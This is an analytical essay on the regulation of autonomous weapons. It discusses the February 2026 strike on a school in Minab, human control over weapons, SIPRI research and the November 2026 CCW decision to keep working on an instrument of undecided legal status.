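On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of that base. A video shows a missile hitting the base while smoke seems to rise from the school. The Intercept (2026) reported that the research group Bellingcat had identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war.

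A preliminary American investigation found that the US military had hit the school by mistake. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

The deeper causes are in dispute. Three unnamed sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". They said the warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, spoke of failures at several levels going back years. Central Command received the investigators'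 findings in April, but Congress had still not seen them more than four months after the strike, according to Egypt Independent (2026).

It is also unclear whether AI played any part in this strike. Bruun and Bo mention reports that armed forces have used AI in attacks in Iran, but the preliminary findings reportedly concern old data that nobody double-checked.

The death tolls also conflict. AP (2026) found that doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies on the first day, which they thought was too low, and that state media soon reported 168 dead. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 civilians killed, and Iranian officials reported at least 175 people. State media later reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. The conflict researchers quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs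 a US strike* probably made the most careful count. They identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168.

Officers chose the coordinates, and a cruise missile sent to a fixed point has very little autonomy, so none of this shows that an autonomous weapon failed. By the standards of the munition example, the missile's area and target were about as narrow as they could be. Those limits did not protect the school because the people who set them apparently thought it was still part of the base.

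A final human decision, like the one Smith's red line would preserve for nuclear weapons, is of little use if the person approving the strike sees only the same outdated record. If CNN's sources are right, a warning on the screen is not enough either, unless someone is obliged to act on it and has time to do so. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the use of outdated data that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

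### Does control cost speed and precision?

Armed forces want autonomy largely because they expect it to make weapons faster and more accurate, and fixed rules about control could take away both advantages. If a sailor had to approve every shot at a volley of incoming missiles, the ship might sink. If every munition needed a working abort link, the army could not use the munition in the example once the enemy started jamming. It might then shell the launcher with ordinary artillery and kill more people in the town.

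Boulanin and colleagues answer much of this well. They propose no single formula for all weapons, and they accept that some defensive tasks are too fast for people. In those cases they want stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to make up for weaker supervision. The sailors can clear the area, restrict the system to objects that move like missiles, and switch it on only when an attack is likely. This control takes no time during the attack because the crew has exercised it beforehand.

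This works less well on land among civilians, where a commander's information can go out of date in minutes. It works worst for weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and so gain the law's protection. For these weapons, Boulanin and colleagues think close human involvement is probably necessary in all circumstances, even to the point of remote control. An army that followed their advice would sometimes be slower than an enemy that did not, and it might have to hold its fire when jamming cut the link to a weapon.

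## What are the prospects for new international rules?

Armies have more reason to limit their own weapons if their enemies do the same, so many states want common rules. In November 2026 the members of the CCW gave the GGE two more years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Russia and the United States both resist binding rules, and the consensus rule lets either of them block a protocol. Other states could make a treaty without them, most likely through the UN General Assembly, but it would not bind either country.

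### What the expert group has agreed

A growing number of states support a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit the types and uses of autonomous weapons that are unlawful in all circumstances, and the second would set limits and requirements for the rest. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this structure suits both a text that restates existing law and one that creates new rules. For example, the first tier could ban weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, which the law already forbids, or it could ban every autonomous weapon designed to attack people, which would be new. This flexibility may explain the approach's popularity, since states can agree on having two tiers without agreeing on what to put in them.

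The GGE finished its three-year task on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a report by consensus, according to a UN transcript. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the description of autonomous weapons includes the words "identify" and "lethal", as some states wanted. According to the article, the description excludes systems if the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the time of the strike.

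The group also listed measures to help armies comply with the law. Armies should use these weapons under responsible human command and control, set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable them where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting the machine too much.

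In a paper for the November conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the GGE had only confirmed general principles and had not agreed on the content of any prohibition or restriction. It wanted two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but is not in the final text.

States also disagree about what human control means. Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room for a commander to make that judgement long before the weapon strikes. The GGE's phrase about responsible command fits both views. An officer who sent a munition to search 400 square kilometres for four hours could claim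 to have acted under responsible command and to have set suitable limits. Settling the matter would take a more detailed rule, and the GGE has not agreed on one.

### Where governments stand

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a non-binding instrument because states could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Yet the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version of the instrument, so speed is a weak argument for its plan.

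Russia has long held that existing law restricts these weapons enough. It has also favoured keeping the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

China's position is harder to classify. Its 2022 working paper proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which resembles the two-tier approach. It described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and extend their own abilities beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. If the ban applied only to weapons that met the whole description, it would exclude almost any weapon that people could stop after starting it.

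Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year, and argued that states should settle the remaining issues in the negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

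On 29 October an even larger majority in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations on an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. However, not all 163 states promised to join a treaty, and a state could vote for negotiations while hoping for a non-binding result.

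Some governments are in between. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. It has an obvious reason to want this, since its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea did not vote for the October resolution. Britain did not join the 50 states either. In 2022 it proposed a document explaining how existing law applies.

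### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and reports Russia's objections second-hand.

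Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, states had put all its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

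At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

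| | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

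The conference's final document, which the UN will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11, requires the GGE to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

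ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, because it calls for an instrument rather than only elements of one. But the GGE can recommend a binding instrument only by consensus, so the dispute that kept delegates up all night will return in 2028, and the same states will be able to block agreement. Unless the United States and Russia change their positions, the most likely result is a non-binding text that explains existing law.

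### Why the talks move slowly

Blanchard and Goussac had tried to explain the slow progress a year earlier. They interviewed officials from all five of the UN's regional groups and people from non-governmental organisations, and studied official documents. The interviews were confidential, which probably made diplomats more candid. But Blanchard and Goussac do not give the number of interviews, so readers cannot tell how many people "some interviewees" refers to.

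The officials disagreed about timing. Some feared that an early treaty would fail to cover the uses of autonomous weapons that turn out to matter most. Others thought that states would act only after a notorious incident, and cited cluster munitions, which Israel used in Lebanon in 2006 and many states agreed to ban two years later. Some expected a binding instrument to take another decade.

A government's position also depends on which ministry writes it. Interviewees said that foreign ministries tend to give more weight to humanitarian risks, and defence ministries to military usefulness. Several governments did not want to accept tighter limits than their current or future adversaries.

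Blanchard and Goussac conclude that states have more common ground than their public statements suggest. States broadly accept the CCW as a suitable forum, the law of war as the main legal basis, and the two-tier approach. In their view, states lack political will and leadership. That may be true of governments such as Japan's, which could accept several kinds of result. It explains less about the United States and Russia, which object to the goal itself, and better leadership from Brazil or Austria would not remove that objection.

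The report contains three recommendations. States should consider the full range of possible policies and be as open as they can about their views on each. Those that want an instrument of any kind, in any forum, should build on the GGE's rolling text. They should also take account of the risks that autonomous weapons share with other military AI, especially decision-support systems.

In a 2026 opinion piece, Blanchard criticised what he called the "ban or bust" mentality, the view that the only choice is a treaty or nothing. He argued that political declarations and guidance on existing law can also influence armies and help lead to a treaty. Some of the officials he and Goussac interviewed agreed that something is better than nothing. Others feared that reluctant states would use a weak agreement as an excuse to go no further.

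The November decision lets states work on the content before they settle the legal form, as Blanchard wanted. But the negotiations also showed the limits of his argument. Delegates had many options that week and still spent the last night fighting over whether the result should be binding, because that was what they disagreed about.

### Has SIPRI influenced the talks?

SIPRI often publishes its work when diplomats are meeting. Laura Bruun's report on the two-tier approach came out in August 2024, and Blanchard and Goussac's in September 2025, both months when the GGE was in session. SIPRI also held a side event with Canada on 3 March 2026 and contributed to the UN's exchanges on military AI that June.

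It is much harder to show that they have changed its course. The limits on targets, area and duration in the GGE's report closely resemble those that Boulanin and colleagues recommended in 2020. But the Red Cross, which co-produced that study, itself argues for such limits in Geneva, and states have proposed similar ones. The November mandate also builds on the GGE's earlier work, as Blanchard and Goussac had advised, but 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in the month Blanchard and Goussac's report appeared. By September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

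The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for Blanchard and Goussac's report. A Dutch diplomat chaired the GGE at the time, and a Swiss ambassador later chaired the review conference. The funding is evidence that the researchers had access to governments at the centre of the talks, but not that their report changed any delegation's position.

### Geneva or New York?

Supporters of the CCW value its expertise and the presence of the main military powers. Some officials told Blanchard and Goussac that a text adopted by consensus has more authority than one adopted by vote, because a large majority in the General Assembly can give a false impression of global agreement. A small group of mostly Western states regards Geneva as the only proper place to discuss the subject.

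The case for New York rests on the General Assembly's wider membership, majority votes and broader agenda. Many officials also liked the idea of a second process because it would put pressure on the first. But none of its supporters had set out a clear long-term plan.

States can use both forums, together or in turn, and Blanchard and Goussac expect the rolling text to be the starting point wherever negotiations take place. The Arms Trade Treaty shows how a move between forums might work. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a UN conference, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote, with Russia and China abstaining. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia never has. The United States signed it but did not ratify it, and later announced that it would not become a party.

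The officials also had reservations about the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some thought its supporters had drafted it in haste. The UN General Assembly convened the conference that negotiated the treaty, although Blanchard and Goussac describe the process as one taken outside the UN.

Løvold concludes from the November conference that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere, but they may hesitate. In 2025 the officials agreed on little about timing except that nobody should choose a new path before the GGE's mandate ended in 2026, and many did not want to prejudge its work. The new mandate gives them the same reason to wait until 2028.

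### Could smaller states go ahead alone?

In his 2025 Yearbook chapter, Smith argued that numerical formulas are no longer enough for arms control and that requiring consensus gives power to those who hold out. He thought coalitions of small and medium powers could act on their own, though nuclear reductions would need the great powers. He did not apply these ideas to autonomous weapons in that chapter.

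Smith's point about numbers applies well to autonomous weapons. A software update could make thousands of remotely piloted drones autonomous, so a cap on how many autonomous weapons a state may own would achieve little. Rules would have to limit how armies use them. November's conference also supports his point about consensus.

A coalition is less certain to work. Small and medium powers agreed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China, and the legal trade in these mines has almost ended. But Russia has used them widely in Ukraine, and the norm was weakest among the neighbours with most reason to fear Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine have since announced that they would leave or suspend the treaty, citing their security.

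Autonomous weapons would probably be a harder case, because armies increasingly want them. A treaty without the main producers could still set a standard, and it would bind any member that makes such weapons. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries and were among the 50 states that called for negotiations. But those states called for talks within the CCW, and the three may not support a treaty that their most powerful ally rejects.

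Smith's exception for nuclear weapons therefore applies at least partly to autonomous weapons. Only the great powers can limit their own autonomous weapons, and they may find it easier to make promises to each other than to 126 other states. An understanding reached in the Chinese–American dialogue on AI, for which SIPRI has made recommendations, could cover weapons that a coalition's treaty would not. But it would leave out Russia and might be as hard to verify as the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions.

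Any agreement would also have to reach the companies that write the software. If armed forces depend on their suppliers as heavily as Bruun and Bo fear, a government could promise to limit a weapon's targets and then find that only the manufacturer knows how the software recognises those targets. The government would need to demand that information in the purchase contract.
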